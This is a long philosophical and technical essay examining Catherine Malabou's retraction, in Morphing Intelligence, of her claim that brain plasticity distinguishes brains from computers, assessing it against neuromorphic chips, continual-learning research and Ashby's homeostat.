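# Catherine Malabou's retraction of the opposition between machines and brain plasticity

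## The earlier view: a plastic brain is not a computer

The French philosopher Catherine Malabou (2008), in *What Should We Do with Our Brain?*, argued that the plasticity of the human brain sets it apart from any computer. In *Morphing Intelligence* (2019), she wrote that she had been wrong and that machines can be plastic too. The French originals came out in 2004 and 2017.

Plasticity has been Malabou's subject from the start. The European Graduate School's *Catherine Malabou*, a profile of her work, traces the concept to her reading of the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, the subject of her dissertation under Jacques Derrida, which was published as a book in 1996. In 2004 she applied the concept to neuroscience, where researchers already used the same word for the way nervous tissue changes. She thought the laboratory findings both tested and confirmed the philosophical meaning (p.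 14). Daniel W. Smith, in *What Should We Do with Our Brain?*, a 2012 review essay named after her book, finds her account of plasticity in neuroscience very enlightening but is not sure that it connects with her analysis of the word and its meanings.

### Plasticity and flexibility

Malabou's definition of plasticity has three parts (p. 5). A plastic thing can receive form, as clay does. It can give form, as the plastic arts and plastic surgery do. It can also destroy form, a sense she draws from *plastique*, the French word for plastic explosive. Flexibility is only the capacity to receive form, a readiness to bend to circumstances. She calls it "plasticity minus its genius" (p. 12), and by genius she means the power to invent a form.

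A block of marble shows the difference between plasticity and flexibility. A sculptor can shape it, but the finished statue will not go back to being a block (p. 15), whereas a rubber band takes any shape one pulls it into and keeps none. Malabou returned to the marble years later, in Frank Ruda and Agon Hamza's *An Interview with Catherine Malabou*, to make a political point. She argued that shaped marble resists deformation, and that replacing plasticity with flexibility erases the notion of resistance. But marble only holds a form and does not make one, so Malabou needs the brain to explain how form is made.

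### Three kinds of plasticity in the brain

Her first chapter describes plasticity at work in development, in learning and in repair (pp. 17–29).

A newborn's brain weighs about 300 grams, a fifth of its adult weight, and goes on developing for some fifteen years. Genes set the plan for this development, and in every human being the fibers from the retina end in the same region at the back of the head. But the body carries out the plan partly by elimination. From the end of gestation through at least the first six months of life, surplus neurons die and useless connections disappear. Malabou compares this cell death to a sculptor's chisel. Genetic control weakens after birth, and the synapses of the visual system, the points of contact between its neurons, mature only once information arrives from outside.

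Neuroscientists usually use "synaptic plasticity" to mean modulation by experience, and the book relies mostly on this sense. A synapse can begin to transmit more strongly, which is called long-term potentiation, or more weakly, which is called long-term depression. When someone learns the piano, the brain depresses the signals that correspond to wrong movements, and the right ones become easier. Both processes are necessary, because if synapses could only strengthen, they would all soon reach their maximum and have no room for anything new (p. 88, note 21). Because these changes depend on what a person has done and experienced, no two brains have the same history, even though their anatomy is much alike (p. 24).

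Repair is the most dramatic of the three. In one example, a stroke destroys part of the right motor cortex and paralyzes the left arm. After a time the elbow and wrist begin to move again, and imaging shows activity on the undamaged left side during the effort. In January 2000, surgeons in Lyon gave Denis Chatelier two new hands, four years after he lost his own in an explosion. His phantom pains disappeared, and his progress in moving the hands suggested that his brain had integrated them. In his foreword, the French neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, on whom Malabou draws throughout, cautions that such substitutions work only within narrow limits and reduce the brain's specialization and performance (p. xiii).

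This describes the mechanisms clearly enough, but it does not yet show that the brain *gives* form in Malabou's strong sense. The sea slug *Aplysia*, another of her examples, also adjusts its synapses, so that repeated harmless touches weaken its withdrawal reflex. One could describe that as mere adaptation, and Malabou complains that scientists very often describe the human case the same way and so treat plasticity as flexibility (pp. 13, 46).

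### The end of the "machine brain"

In the second chapter, Malabou uses the neuroscience to argue against the idea that the brain is a machine that issues orders from a center. She writes that people still imagine the brain this way, and from page 33 she criticizes two versions of the idea.

The older one comes from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who in *Matter and Memory* compared the brain to a central telephone exchange, which puts calls through or makes them wait but adds nothing to what it receives. Bergson used the comparison to play down the brain's role. In a reflex, excitation passes straight to the motor mechanisms; in a more complex action, it detours through the cortex, which adds only a choice among possible movements. Malabou answers that such an organ could neither create nor improvise, and that the comparison ignores how synapses change, since they can transmit signals better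 with frequent use and telephone lines do not.

The computer then became the dominant comparison, by her dating from the 1950s to the end of the 1980s. In her reconstruction, the analogy holds that thinking is calculating and calculating is programming, so the brain and the computer are both physical structures that manipulate symbols under the control of a program (p. 35). Against this view she cites Jeannerod, who had headed a section of his book *La nature de l'esprit* with the statement that the comparison is not pertinent. He held that a multidimensional map represents nervous activity better than a sequence of symbols does. On his account, the brain continually proposes solutions that fit a person's history and needs, rather than passing the mind's commands down to the body.

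Malabou also cites the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who called the brain an "acentered system" (p. 36). Neurons do not form a continuous tissue, so signals have to cross the gaps between them, and every crossing involves some chance. If the connections change with use, and no center holds the program for the rest, then the brain has "a certain margin of improvisation" (p. 35) that a fixed program lacks. Malabou therefore concludes that the cybernetic metaphor, which treats the brain as a device for control and communication, has "had its day" (p. 34).

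The argument is good against the idea that the brain runs one fixed program from one place, since such a brain could hardly recover the use of an arm as the stroke patient did. But Malabou gives evidence only about brains, for which she cites neuroscientists. For computers, she relies on the stock image of the program and examines no particular machine. Her own endnote defines artificial intelligence as the construction of programs that can, among other things, learn (p. 89, note 5), and such programs are not obviously the fixed kind that her main text describes.

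### Did the book leave room for plastic machines?

In a passage that is easy to overlook (pp. 36–38), Malabou remarks that rigid centrality is "not pertinent even for describing machines." She puts off the general comparison of brain and machine to "another book," and she blames the cliché of the all-powerful program for a shallow hostility to technology. She then praises the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended an analogy between brain and computer in *Consciousness Explained* for a reason she had not expected. A computer, Dennett wrote, has a fixed architecture but "huge amounts of plasticity thanks to the memory." Malabou declines to decide whether the forward-looking machine he describes exists, but she takes from him the suggestion that plasticity is perhaps nothing but "the eventlike dimension of the mechanical" (p. 38).

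Read literally, that sentence removes any barrier between plasticity and machines. The tone of the rest of the book is quite different. Malabou calls the machine a "program without promise" (p. 9) and says that the models of the telephone exchange and the computer call to mind the old Soviet system (p. 53). Readers remembered this side of the book. The Wire's *The Ever Changing Nature of Human Intelligence*, for instance, describes her as having privileged the plasticity of the brain over the determinism of the computer.

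Malabou also remembers her earlier view this way in the preface to *Morphing Intelligence*, where she recalls long believing that neuronal plasticity "proscribed any comparison" between the brain and machines (p. xvii). The earlier book makes a weaker claim. On page 35, she rejects the central function that people associate with computers, but also says that the mechanical paradigm remains, up to a point, indispensable for thinking about the brain. She probably assumed that the computers of her day were not plastic and built her argument on that assumption, though for three pages she recognized that it was an assumption.

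### What rested on the contrast

It helps to pull apart three claims that run together in the book:

- (a) Machines lack plasticity.
- (b) The brain therefore cannot be equated with a computer.
- (c) Plasticity grounds human freedom and political resistance.

Claim (b) follows from (a), given the neuroscience. Claim (c) is the one Malabou cared about. Smith reads the whole book as a work on freedom that reverses Kant's question and asks why we are not free, even though science now finds indeterminacy at the most basic levels of nature.

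Malabou's answer is political. She draws on *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, by the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello, which observes that companies in the 1990s replaced visible hierarchy with networks and began to prize staff who adapt, relocate and reconnect at will. This vocabulary is so close to that of brain science that insecure work starts to look natural. People with depression, the long-term unemployed and patients with Alzheimer's disease are all seen as people with broken connections (pp. 47–52). Such an order would be justified if the brain could only bend, but Malabou holds that it can also give form and refuse it, which leaves people able to say no (p. 79).

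(a) matters because Malabou's title question makes sense only if the machine picture is wrong. If the brain were a rigid mechanism under complete genetic control, she writes, it would be "completely in vain" to ask what we should do with it (p. 4). She concedes that rejecting this picture is not enough, because a brain without a center or a fixed structure suits the new style of management perfectly well (p. 40). In 2008, she therefore associates the machine with rigidity and the ideal employee with flexibility, and presents plasticity as an alternative to both. When she later sums up the book as a contrast between biological plasticity and "technological flexibility" (*Morphing Intelligence*, p. 92), she associates the machine with flexibility instead, without noting the change.

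Claim (a) also protects (c) from a possible counterexample. If a device were fully plastic and still did whatever its owner wanted, plasticity would not be sufficient for freedom. That case could seem remote as long as only living nervous systems were plastic, although the sea slug already comes close to it. Malabou sees the difficulty at least with slugs, since she says that potentiation and depression cannot be the last word on the plasticity of a self (p. 67).

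### Can biology supply freedom?

Malabou proposes a fourth, "intermediate" plasticity, not described by neuroscientists, to explain how synapses give rise to a self (p. 69). It would connect the conscious person with what the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls the proto-self, the brain's continuous, unconscious representation of the body's state. Damasio thinks neural patterns translate smoothly into mental images, but Malabou insists that there is a break. In her view, the neuronal and the mental resist each other, and only an "ontological explosion" could lead from one to the other (p. 72).

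The historian of science Ruth Leys, in *On Catherine Malabou's What Should We Do with Our Brain?*, an essay on the site nonsite.org, finds this account close to laughable, because saying that the mental arises from the neuronal across a gap only restates the mind-body problem. She adds that the talk of explosions is as metaphorical as anything Malabou criticizes in Damasio. Her sharpest point concerns a passage where Malabou quotes Jeannerod as saying that the biological function of intentional action is to generate new properties, not to maintain a constant state (p. 75). A biological account of freedom has to explain intentionality, the capacity of a mind to be directed at something or to mean to do something. On Leys's reading, Malabou treats it, without argument, as one more biological process and then uses it to produce the freedom she wanted.

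Leys quotes Malabou carelessly in two places that matter. Malabou wrote that the mental draws its identity from "the disappearance of the neuronal" (p. 72), but Leys omits the disappearance. Malabou also wrote that "resistance" makes transformation possible (p. 71), which Leys misquotes as "contradiction." Both slips make Malabou's position look emptier than it is. The objection still stands, though, because the correct wording does not explain how the disappearance comes about.

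Malabou's best reply is that she never relied on biology alone. She says no one can prove that all mental activity is translated neuronal activity, and that where proof runs out, scientists interpret, whether they admit it or not (pp. 62–64). She offers her own account as "meta-neurobiological," on the model of Freud's metapsychology, meaning that it openly goes beyond observation (p. 70). This also separates her from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, although Leys thinks their views hardly differ. Malabou presents Ricoeur as holding that knowledge of the brain teaches us nothing about ourselves. She holds that thought is "nothing but nature," but a nature that has come into conflict with itself (pp. 81–82).

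That reply answers the charge of inconsistency better than it explains how plasticity could produce freedom. Smith also cannot see how a Hegelian contradiction solves a problem in neuroscience, and he suggests a more modest reading. He thinks Malabou's real position is closer to that of Foucault and Deleuze, for whom freedom is a practice of forming oneself and making something new. Plasticity would then be a condition of freedom rather than its source. The biology would not have to produce intentions, only leave enough undetermined for such a practice to work on, and the three kinds of plasticity plausibly do so.

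This version is easier to defend, but Pete Mandik (2009), in his review of *What Should We Do with Our Brain?*, asks whether someone who did not know that we have brains could recommend the same refusal of docility. He also observes that the "plastic" in "brain plasticity" does not mean explosive, which weakens any argument that derives resistance from *plastique*. The marble example is a safer basis for resistance, though a statue does not resist for reasons. Malabou's answer to the question about brains is that people now appeal to neuroscience to justify the demand for flexibility, so a critic has to address the neuroscience too. Mandik reasonably wanted more textual evidence that neuroscientists contribute to this, since much of her case relies on short extracts, including one from a psychiatrist's conference address and Damasio's passing phrase about "harmonious and mature" personalities.

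## The retraction and the chips that prompted it

Malabou returned to the comparison between brains and machines in May 2015, in three lectures at the University of California, Irvine. They became a French book in 2017, and the English translation, *Morphing Intelligence*, followed in 2019 with a postscript dated April 2018. The French edition's full title, given in Fournier's (2018) review *L'intelligence, toujours artificielle*, ends with the question *Que faire de leur cerveau bleu ?*, "What should we do with their blue brain?" Her 2004 title had asked the same question about "our" brain.

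### Four passages of self-correction

Malabou corrects herself in four places, and what she takes back varies. In the preface, she asks readers to treat the new book as a critique of the old one. She does not yet withdraw claim (b), that the brain cannot be equated with a computer, but she now writes that "synaptic" chips, processors with circuits in the form of artificial neurons and synapses, have seriously challenged it (p. xvii).

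Malabou is much blunter on page 82. After a long discussion of epigenesis, the gradual formation of the brain through exchange with its surroundings, she remarks that she could stop there with her old hopes intact. But she says recent work in artificial intelligence has shown her that the conclusions of the earlier book were "wrongheaded." Those hopes included a new conception of freedom, so on a literal reading she also retracts claim (c), that plasticity grounds freedom and resistance. Yet the evidence she then gives is about machines, and none of it shows that plasticity cannot support freedom.

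On pages 90 and 91 she quotes her own statement that the cybernetic metaphor has "had its day," calls the statement pathetic, and gives up (b) outright. Her reason is that plasticity has become programmable. She acknowledges that programmed plasticity may sound like a contradiction, but answers that genes program the brain's plasticity too, which is "programmed not to be programmed." This is a good answer because it removes one bad reason for thinking that whatever runs a program must be rigid. A page later she also gives up claim (a), that machines lack plasticity, writing that the difference between biological plasticity and technological flexibility "did not, therefore, exist" (p. 92).

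By page 113 she has read David Bates on the history of artificial intelligence, and her regret has turned into something like relief. She writes, "I was indeed mistaken," and withdraws both (a) and (b). She also claims that brain and computer have a "structural identity" and that plasticity is where they meet. This new claim needs far more evidence than the denial of (a), because a single plastic machine is enough to refute the statement that machines lack plasticity, while structural identity requires brains and computers to share a kind of organization.

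Malabou never explicitly withdraws (c). She comes closest at the start of her third chapter, where she imagines the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu scolding her for having seen neuronal plasticity as a way to freedom, when power can shape brains as it shapes bodies (pp. 97–98). This criticism does not depend on chips, and she could have made it in 2004, as to some extent she did.

### A chip with a million neurons

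Malabou recalls that her doubts began shortly after the earlier book came out, but the Tech Times news article that she says prompted them dates from August 2014, ten years after the French original and six after the translation. The article was about TrueNorth, a chip that IBM had built in a program with the US military called SyNAPSE, an acronym in which the "P" stands for "Plastic."

An ordinary computer follows the design associated with the mathematician John von Neumann, in which the processor and memory are separate and data must travel between them. As a result, fast processors spend most of their time idle, according to Indiveri and Liu's (2015) survey of brain-inspired hardware, *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems*. A biological synapse, by contrast, stores information and computes with it in the same place.

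TrueNorth comes closer to the biological arrangement. Its 5.4 billion transistors form 4,096 cores, and each core holds 256 artificial neurons and a grid of 256 by 256 possible connections, or synapses, any of which the programmer can switch on or off. That gives about a million neurons and 256 million synapses. A neuron adds up the pulses that reach it, gradually loses part of the total, and sends out a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The cores work in parallel and use little power when idle, and the chip keeps running if some of them fail. IBM also joined sixteen chips into a system with sixteen million neurons.

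In Malabou's view, the chip does not imitate a synapse but "is a synapse" (p. 83), so she finds the journalist's headline, which said the chip mimics the human brain, misleading. On the next page she calls the chip's form of intelligence plastic because such chips can modify the efficiency of their cores, which also stop when not in use.

### TrueNorth could not learn

On the next page, she quotes Dharmendra Modha, the leader of the IBM team, who says that the team envisions "augmenting our neurosynaptic cores with synaptic plasticity" to make a new generation of computers capable of online learning, that is, of learning while they run (p. 85). His plan to add plasticity implies that the existing cores lacked it. Indiveri and Liu, writing a month after the lectures, confirm that the synapses on TrueNorth have no plasticity mechanism, so they can neither learn online nor form memories. Engineers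 trained networks for the chip on ordinary computers and then loaded the finished settings onto it. With some ingenuity, a designer can work around the synapses' lack of plasticity by wiring groups of these simple neurons together to emulate a learning rule.

Like the lines in Bergson's telephone exchange, the connections on TrueNorth do not improve with use, which is a serious failure by the standard of Malabou's earlier book. Indiveri and Liu also note that a dynamic process clears away unused synapses in biological systems, whereas on the chip they stay and take up space.

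Several of her details are also wrong. She dates the chip to 2013 instead of August 2014, and in an endnote she dates Modha's text to August 2015, a year too late and three months after the lectures. She repeats Modha's remark that TrueNorth "has no clock," although a 1-kilohertz clock divides its neurons' activity into one-millisecond steps. These errors don't affect the argument much, but they suggest that she worked quickly from press material.

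The press material used the word "plasticity" loosely. Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember*, about an earlier IBM prototype, said the hardware had synaptic plasticity, and explained this to mean that its regions could be reconfigured for tasks they did not have at first. Neuroscientists use the word more narrowly. If reconfiguration were enough, any programmable computer would have plasticity.

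Malabou treats the break with von Neumann's design and the arrival of plasticity as one event, but two other machines in Indiveri and Liu's survey show that they are separate. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, consists of conventional processors with much the same memory hierarchy as any computer, and it can run a wide variety of learning models. BrainScaleS, a European system, had learning circuits in the synapses themselves, with some 50 million plastic synapses and 200,000 neurons on a single silicon wafer. So plastic hardware existed when she gave her lectures, and it would have been a much better example. Both machines had become part of the Human Brain Project, which she discusses a few pages later, listing neuromorphic computing among its six platforms (p. 93).

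### Simulated brains

The Human Brain Project was a ten-year European research program that began in 2013 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. It built on Blue Brain, which Markram had founded in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate a brain in a computer, beginning with a single column of a rat's cortex. According to Malabou (pp. 93–94), the first artificial column, of 10,000 neurons, dates from 2008, and a circuit of a hundred columns, or a million cells, from 2011. She gives 2023 as the target date for a simulated human brain of 100 billion cells, a hundred thousand times as many as in the 2011 circuit.

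Malabou knew about the doubts over the Human Brain Project. She mentions the open letter of July 2014 in which nearly eight hundred neuroscientists criticized its cost, centralization and unconvincing results. The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 and Blue Brain at the end of 2024, neither having simulated a human brain.

That failure barely weakens claim (a). Blue Brain ran on a conventional supercomputer, and even a perfect simulation would have shown only that a computer can calculate how a plastic brain behaves, not that the computer's own circuits change with use. The failure matters more for Malabou's claim of structural identity, because right after announcing that identity she writes that synaptic chips let us glimpse "a perfect simulation of the human brain" (p. 114). IBM designed TrueNorth to recognize objects and process sensor signals at low power, and it was not a step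 toward such a simulation.

Her other two sources are weaker still. She cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast, in *The Singularity Is Near*, that machines will rewrite their own programs and become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the 2020s (pp. 89–90). She also cites Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which Samantha, an operating system, grows with its user and has a love affair with him. She says the film shocked her as much as the chip did (p. 92). The film can show what living with a plastic machine would be like, but not that anyone has built one.

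### Chips that learn while they run

Another company, Intel, has since built the generation of hardware that Modha hoped for. Intel's web page *Neuromorphic Computing* describes Loihi 2 as the second generation of its research processor and Hala Point as a system of 1.15 billion neurons. Each Loihi 2 core has a learning engine that can change synapses while the chip is running.

Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, describe what they believe is the first system on that chip to learn from a stream of examples one at a time. It has to recognize forty classes of object from video. Each "prototype" neuron stores one typical pattern in the weights of its input synapses. When a new image arrives, the neuron with the best match fires first and silences the others, and its label counts as the answer. A supervisor then reports whether the answer was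 right, and only the winning neuron changes:

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,(r\,\mathbf{x} - |r|\,y\,\mathbf{w})$$

Here **w** stands for the neuron's weights, **x** for the input and *y* for how well the two match. The feedback *r* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the weights move toward the input or away from it, and the last term keeps them from growing without limit. α is the neuron's own plasticity, which also changes, so a neuron can start out very plastic and become less so later. If no neuron fires, a detector classifies the image as new and assigns an unused neuron to store it.

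This is synaptic plasticity in the neuroscientific sense. But the version that Hajizada and colleagues ran on the chip is simpler. Each neuron learns its pattern once and never revises it, and the system responds to a mistake by recruiting another neuron instead. A separate, fixed network on an ordinary graphics processor turns the video into features before the chip receives anything.

The system still performed well. Its accuracy on a class of object fell from its best to its final level by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with 65 for a network that the team simply went on training. Each step of predicting and learning took a third of a millisecond and used 341 times less energy than a standard method on a conventional board. The standard method avoids forgetting by rehearsing stored examples, and with more training data it was 0.8 points more accurate than the system.

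### Networks that stop learning

Most artificial intelligence consists of deep neural networks, software with many layers of artificial neurons, running on conventional processors rather than such chips. These networks change through experience, since training adjusts millions or billions of connection weights in response to examples. But as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, engineers almost always train the network first and then hold its weights constant while people use it.

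To see what happens if training never stops, the team gave networks a long sequence of tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Networks trained with standard methods gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, measured the decline on tasks that each required the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the two-thousandth, about the level of a network that can learn only linear relations.

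Here the network fails at the new task, whereas in the better-known problem of forgetting, new learning overwrites old. Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. This illustrates Malabou's idea of plasticity as the destruction of form well, though it came too late for her book.

In the same year, *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) still described neural networks as unable to balance forgetting against loss of plasticity. Purely linear networks keep their capacity to learn, but only because they can represent so little. Researchers have not agreed on what causes the loss of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites work that attributes it to the curvature of the error surface, and other work on dormant neurons.

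Practical methods have meanwhile improved. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from the German manufacturer Bosch, in which 25 product configurations appeared one after another. At that scale, keeping old sensor data and retraining from scratch is often impractical. Models that learned each new configuration while retaining what they had learned about earlier ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives that included separate models for each configuration.

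The language models that people now talk to every day usually do not change their weights in use. They adapt through what engineers call in-context learning, in which the model uses earlier text or examples to produce its next answer. Hajizada and colleagues note that this involves no weight update. An assistant can therefore seem to get to know its user, much as Samantha does, while the underlying network stays the same. In the terms of Malabou's first book, this is closer to the rubber band than to the marble, because the model keeps no trace of the text once it is gone. The developer can train the model further and release a new version, but that change happens outside the conversation.

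### How much of the correction stands

Malabou was right to give up claim (a), but TrueNorth was the wrong reason. Her own text contains better reasons. On page 86 she quotes the computer scientist Luc Steels, who dates the development of neural networks to the 1980s, and her postscript discusses a 1982 network that learns patterns as stable states (pp. 148–149). If such machines count as plastic, the claim was already false when she made it in 2004.

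In the postscript, Malabou also improves the case by turning to memristors, electrical switches that store and process information in the same place and whose resistance depends on the voltage and current that have previously passed through them (pp. 147–148). This dependence on past activity makes a memristor a much better candidate for an artificial synapse than an on-off connection. She is less careful about software. She conflates recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, with deep learning, a way of training networks with many layers, and treats both as cases of a routine that defines itself. Her argument needs only the simpler point, which she also makes, that these systems improve by processing examples, without a program written for the task.

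Without (a), she has lost her argument for claim (b), but (b) may still be true. She moves too quickly from "machines can be plastic" to "brain and computer are structurally identical." Most deployed networks are trained and then run with their connections fixed, while a brain's synapses normally keep changing. TrueNorth tolerates broken cores, but its surviving cores do not reorganize themselves to take over the lost work, as a stroke patient's brain did when the patient regained the use of an arm. The evidence so far supports an overlap between brains and some machines in one kind of plasticity, the kind involved in learning.

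The learning chips are also a problem for claim (c), though Malabou's poor choice of example may have hidden this from her. The neurons in the Loihi design strengthen or weaken their synapses according to whether a supervisor approves of the answer. This is real plasticity, but the supervisor's judgment entirely directs it. Something must therefore be added to plasticity before it can have anything to do with the power to say no, and merely being alive can no longer be that addition.

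## Why automatism and plasticity can converge, and what stays distinctively human

In her third chapter, Malabou turns from whether a chip can be plastic to whether automatic behavior is the opposite of free behavior. If it isn't, a plastic machine is not a contradiction, and it matters much less that TrueNorth was a poor example.

### The argument in five steps

Malabou does not number her argument, but it runs roughly as follows (pp. 99–118):

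1. "Automatism" has two meanings. It can be an involuntary movement, like a reflex, but the Greek *automatos* also means "that which moves by itself," spontaneously (p. 100).
2. Human intelligence is itself a kind of automatism. For the American philosopher John Dewey, it is a method of solving problems, and the method is a habit like any other (p. 104).
3. This habit can interrupt other habits when they stop working. An automatism can therefore break its own routine and still be an automatism (p. 108).
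4. The founders of computing wanted machines that could do the same, that is, machines that would break down and reorganize themselves (pp. 116–117).
5. So plasticity does not divide the brain from the machine. It is where the two meet (p. 113).

The double meaning of a Greek word proves little, since a word can have two senses without everything it names having both properties. The argument depends mostly on Dewey. Suppose a teacher's usual explanation fails with a new class. On Dewey's account, the teacher senses a difficulty, locates and defines it, thinks of a possible solution, reasons out what would follow, and tests it by further observation (p. 102). The material for this comes from older habits, which were themselves once answers to problems (p. 103). The teacher can therefore do something new while relying on habit throughout.

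This is a good reply to the view that automatic processes can only repeat themselves. But Dewey is describing people, who live among other people and learn to see a situation from several sides. To show that a machine could do the same, Malabou needs evidence about machines, and she takes it from David Bates, whom she credits with her "conversion" (p. 113).

### What the first computer designers wanted

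In his essay in *Plasticity and Pathology*, a collection edited by Bates and Bassiri (2015), Bates argues that computer pioneers got their interest in breakdown from brain science. The psychologist Karl Lashley had removed pieces of animals' brains and found that the animals could often still run the mazes they had learned. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who treated people with brain injuries, thought that even a healthy organism keeps passing through small catastrophes and has to find a new order after each one.

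In 1943 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was reading William James on the plasticity of nervous tissue. By 1947 he had concluded that a machine could benefit from breaking, because a break changes its organization and gives it "fresh chances" of reaching an equilibrium. Alan Turing told Ashby in 1946 that he was more interested in modeling the brain than in practical uses of the computer, and he later described an infant's cortex as an unorganized machine that teaching organizes. John von Neumann wanted designers to treat error as essential to how a computer works.

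Bates quotes Turing as writing, "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The English text of *Morphing Intelligence* nearly reverses this by having Turing grant that we might expect a machine to be infallible and add that "we can also expect it to be intelligent" (p. 117). The slip hides the point Malabou needs, that an intelligent machine must be able to make mistakes.

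She also presents Bates as agreeing with her more than he does. He wrote his history to resist the idea that human thinking is entirely automatic, and his last paragraph calls for an account of human nature "in terms of what is not automatic." Malabou quotes the next sentence but omits this one (p. 118). Bates thinks a thinking being's automatic side rests on a more basic plasticity, whereas Malabou thinks the power to interrupt belongs to automatism itself. His history supports her claim that the pioneers did not equate machines with rigid routine, but one can accept it without accepting that brain and computer are structurally identical.

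### Ashby's homeostat

Wanting a self-reorganizing machine is one thing and having one is another. Ashby built his, the homeostat, in the 1940s. It has four units that act on one another, each with a magnet that can swing away from its center. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, a paper about a later version that moves around, gives the motion of each unit as

$$\ddot{x}_i = h\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_{i,k}\,x_k - j\,\dot{x}_i$$

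Here *x*ᵢ is the distance of a unit's magnet from its center, and each weight *a* sets how strongly and in which direction one unit pushes another. *h* and *j* are constants, and the last term damps the movement. In Ashby's machine, *n* is 4.

If the weights are suitable, the magnets settle back after a push; otherwise they swing further and further out. According to Strix Research, a site that restates Ashby's book *Design for a Brain*, a relay closes once a magnet passes about 45 degrees, and a stepping switch then moves to another setting. The switch keeps stepping at regular intervals until its magnet comes back within the limit, and the machine then keeps the setting it has reached. Each of the four units has one such switch with 25 positions, so the machine has 25⁴, or 390,625, possible settings. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers.

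In a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web quotes, Ashby imagined the homeostat keeping a plane level. The homeostat at first makes the plane's deviation worse, until the growing deviation sets the machine's switches moving. When the switches reach the first suitable value, the machine returns the plane to the horizontal.

Whether the homeostat changes itself depends on how one describes it. If the magnets are the machine and the switches are its settings, it becomes a different machine whenever a switch moves, but if magnets and switches are counted together as eight variables, it is a single machine that follows the same rule throughout. Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture on such systems, traces this ambiguity to the distinction between variables and parameters, and is willing to say that a system that reorganizes itself in this way has learned. A brain can also be described in either way,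 since its synapses can count as settings or as moving parts. That the homeostat is determinate is therefore no reason to deny that it is plastic.

### Does the homeostat give form?

The homeostat receives form, since outside disturbances set off its changes. It also keeps a setting until something upsets it, which a rubber band cannot do. Malabou told Grau and Zahm that, for Hegel, a plastic system is one that transforms itself from the inside. The homeostat does that too, because its own relay starts the change.

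It is harder to show that the homeostat gives form. Ashby set the limit on the magnets, and every change serves to bring them back within it. As Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* explains, the structural changes are adaptive relative to such values. The homeostat cannot detect that 45 degrees was the wrong limit, so in Malabou's vocabulary it is flexible, though it has a memory. Ashby also supplied all 390,625 settings in advance, and the machine only picks among them. This counts less against it, because Malabou's own example of the brain as sculpture is the death of surplus neurons, which also selects from an existing stock.

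The homeostat doesn't break form in the explosive sense either, because an old setting stays on the switch and can recur, whereas a sculptor can't restore the original block. It also falls short of Dewey's standard. Malabou insists that identifying a problem takes more than observing that something is wrong (p. 102), and a relay that closes at 45 degrees registers only that something is wrong. In his companion essay, *Unity, Plasticity, Catastrophe*, Bates writes that cybernetics joined machines and organisms by their shared capacity to "respond flexibly" to a changing environment. He was not using Malabou's terms, but the homeostat is flexible in her sense too.

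### Can a machine be ill?

The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who also trained as a doctor, would have expected this result. "There is no mechanical pathology," he wrote in a 1948 essay (quoted on p. 117). A child who loses half the brain to a stroke can still speak, because other regions take over language. Malabou says that the brain "can regenerate," but the lost half does not grow back. In Canguilhem's view, a living thing in such a crisis can create new norms for itself, while a machine can only conform to norms of consistency and predictability.

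The homeostat refutes him if "pathology" means any disorder from which a system recovers by reorganizing itself. It does not refute his point about norms, because after every upset it returns to the limits that Ashby chose, whereas a patient may recover into a different way of living and consider that healthy.

Malabou answers him with the philosopher of technology Gilbert Simondon, who denied that machines become more perfect as they become more automatic. Simondon thought a good machine keeps a "margin of indetermination" that leaves it open to outside information. He also called the human being "a rather dangerous automaton," always liable to invent and to give itself new structures. This is a strong answer to the charge that machines must be rigid, but the remark about new structures concerns people. Simondon claims only that machines can be open to information, and a machine that is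 open in this way may still take its norms from someone else.

Five pages after declaring that the brain and the computer are structurally identical, Malabou says that it is "not a matter of choosing" between that view and the view that they are opposites (p. 118). She recommends *Gelassenheit*, Martin Heidegger's word for a calm letting-be, and proposes letting natural and artificial intelligence develop side by side. Her claim of structural identity therefore seems less like a finding than one side of a tension she wants to preserve.

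### What Malabou gives up and what she keeps

Plasticity can no longer be treated as a privilege of human beings, or even of living ones, so Malabou now calls it futile to defend "natural" intelligence against technology (p. 115). Her reason is that intelligence was never purely natural. It is "always already artificial" (p. 99), because schooling, custom and power turn bodies into automatons long before any computer does. In the postscript, she also accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, showed some creativity, and she sees no point in seeking comfort in fields of invention that machines supposedly cannot enter (pp. 150–151).

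Malabou's critique of power still holds almost entirely, because it never depended on machines being rigid. In 2004 the head of the French broadcaster TF1 described the advertising slots it sold as "human-brain free time," and Malabou wonders whether brain plasticity now means much the same thing, a readiness to adapt to any content (p. 98). She also criticizes people who use the brain to defend their tastes. The pianist Jérôme Ducros argued in a lecture at the Collège de France that atonal music cannot engage listeners' sense of expectation, and his defenders appealed to neuroscience. Malabou replies that the brain is not "made" for tonal music (p. 137), but she cites no experiment, so her reply shows only that plasticity can support either side of the dispute.

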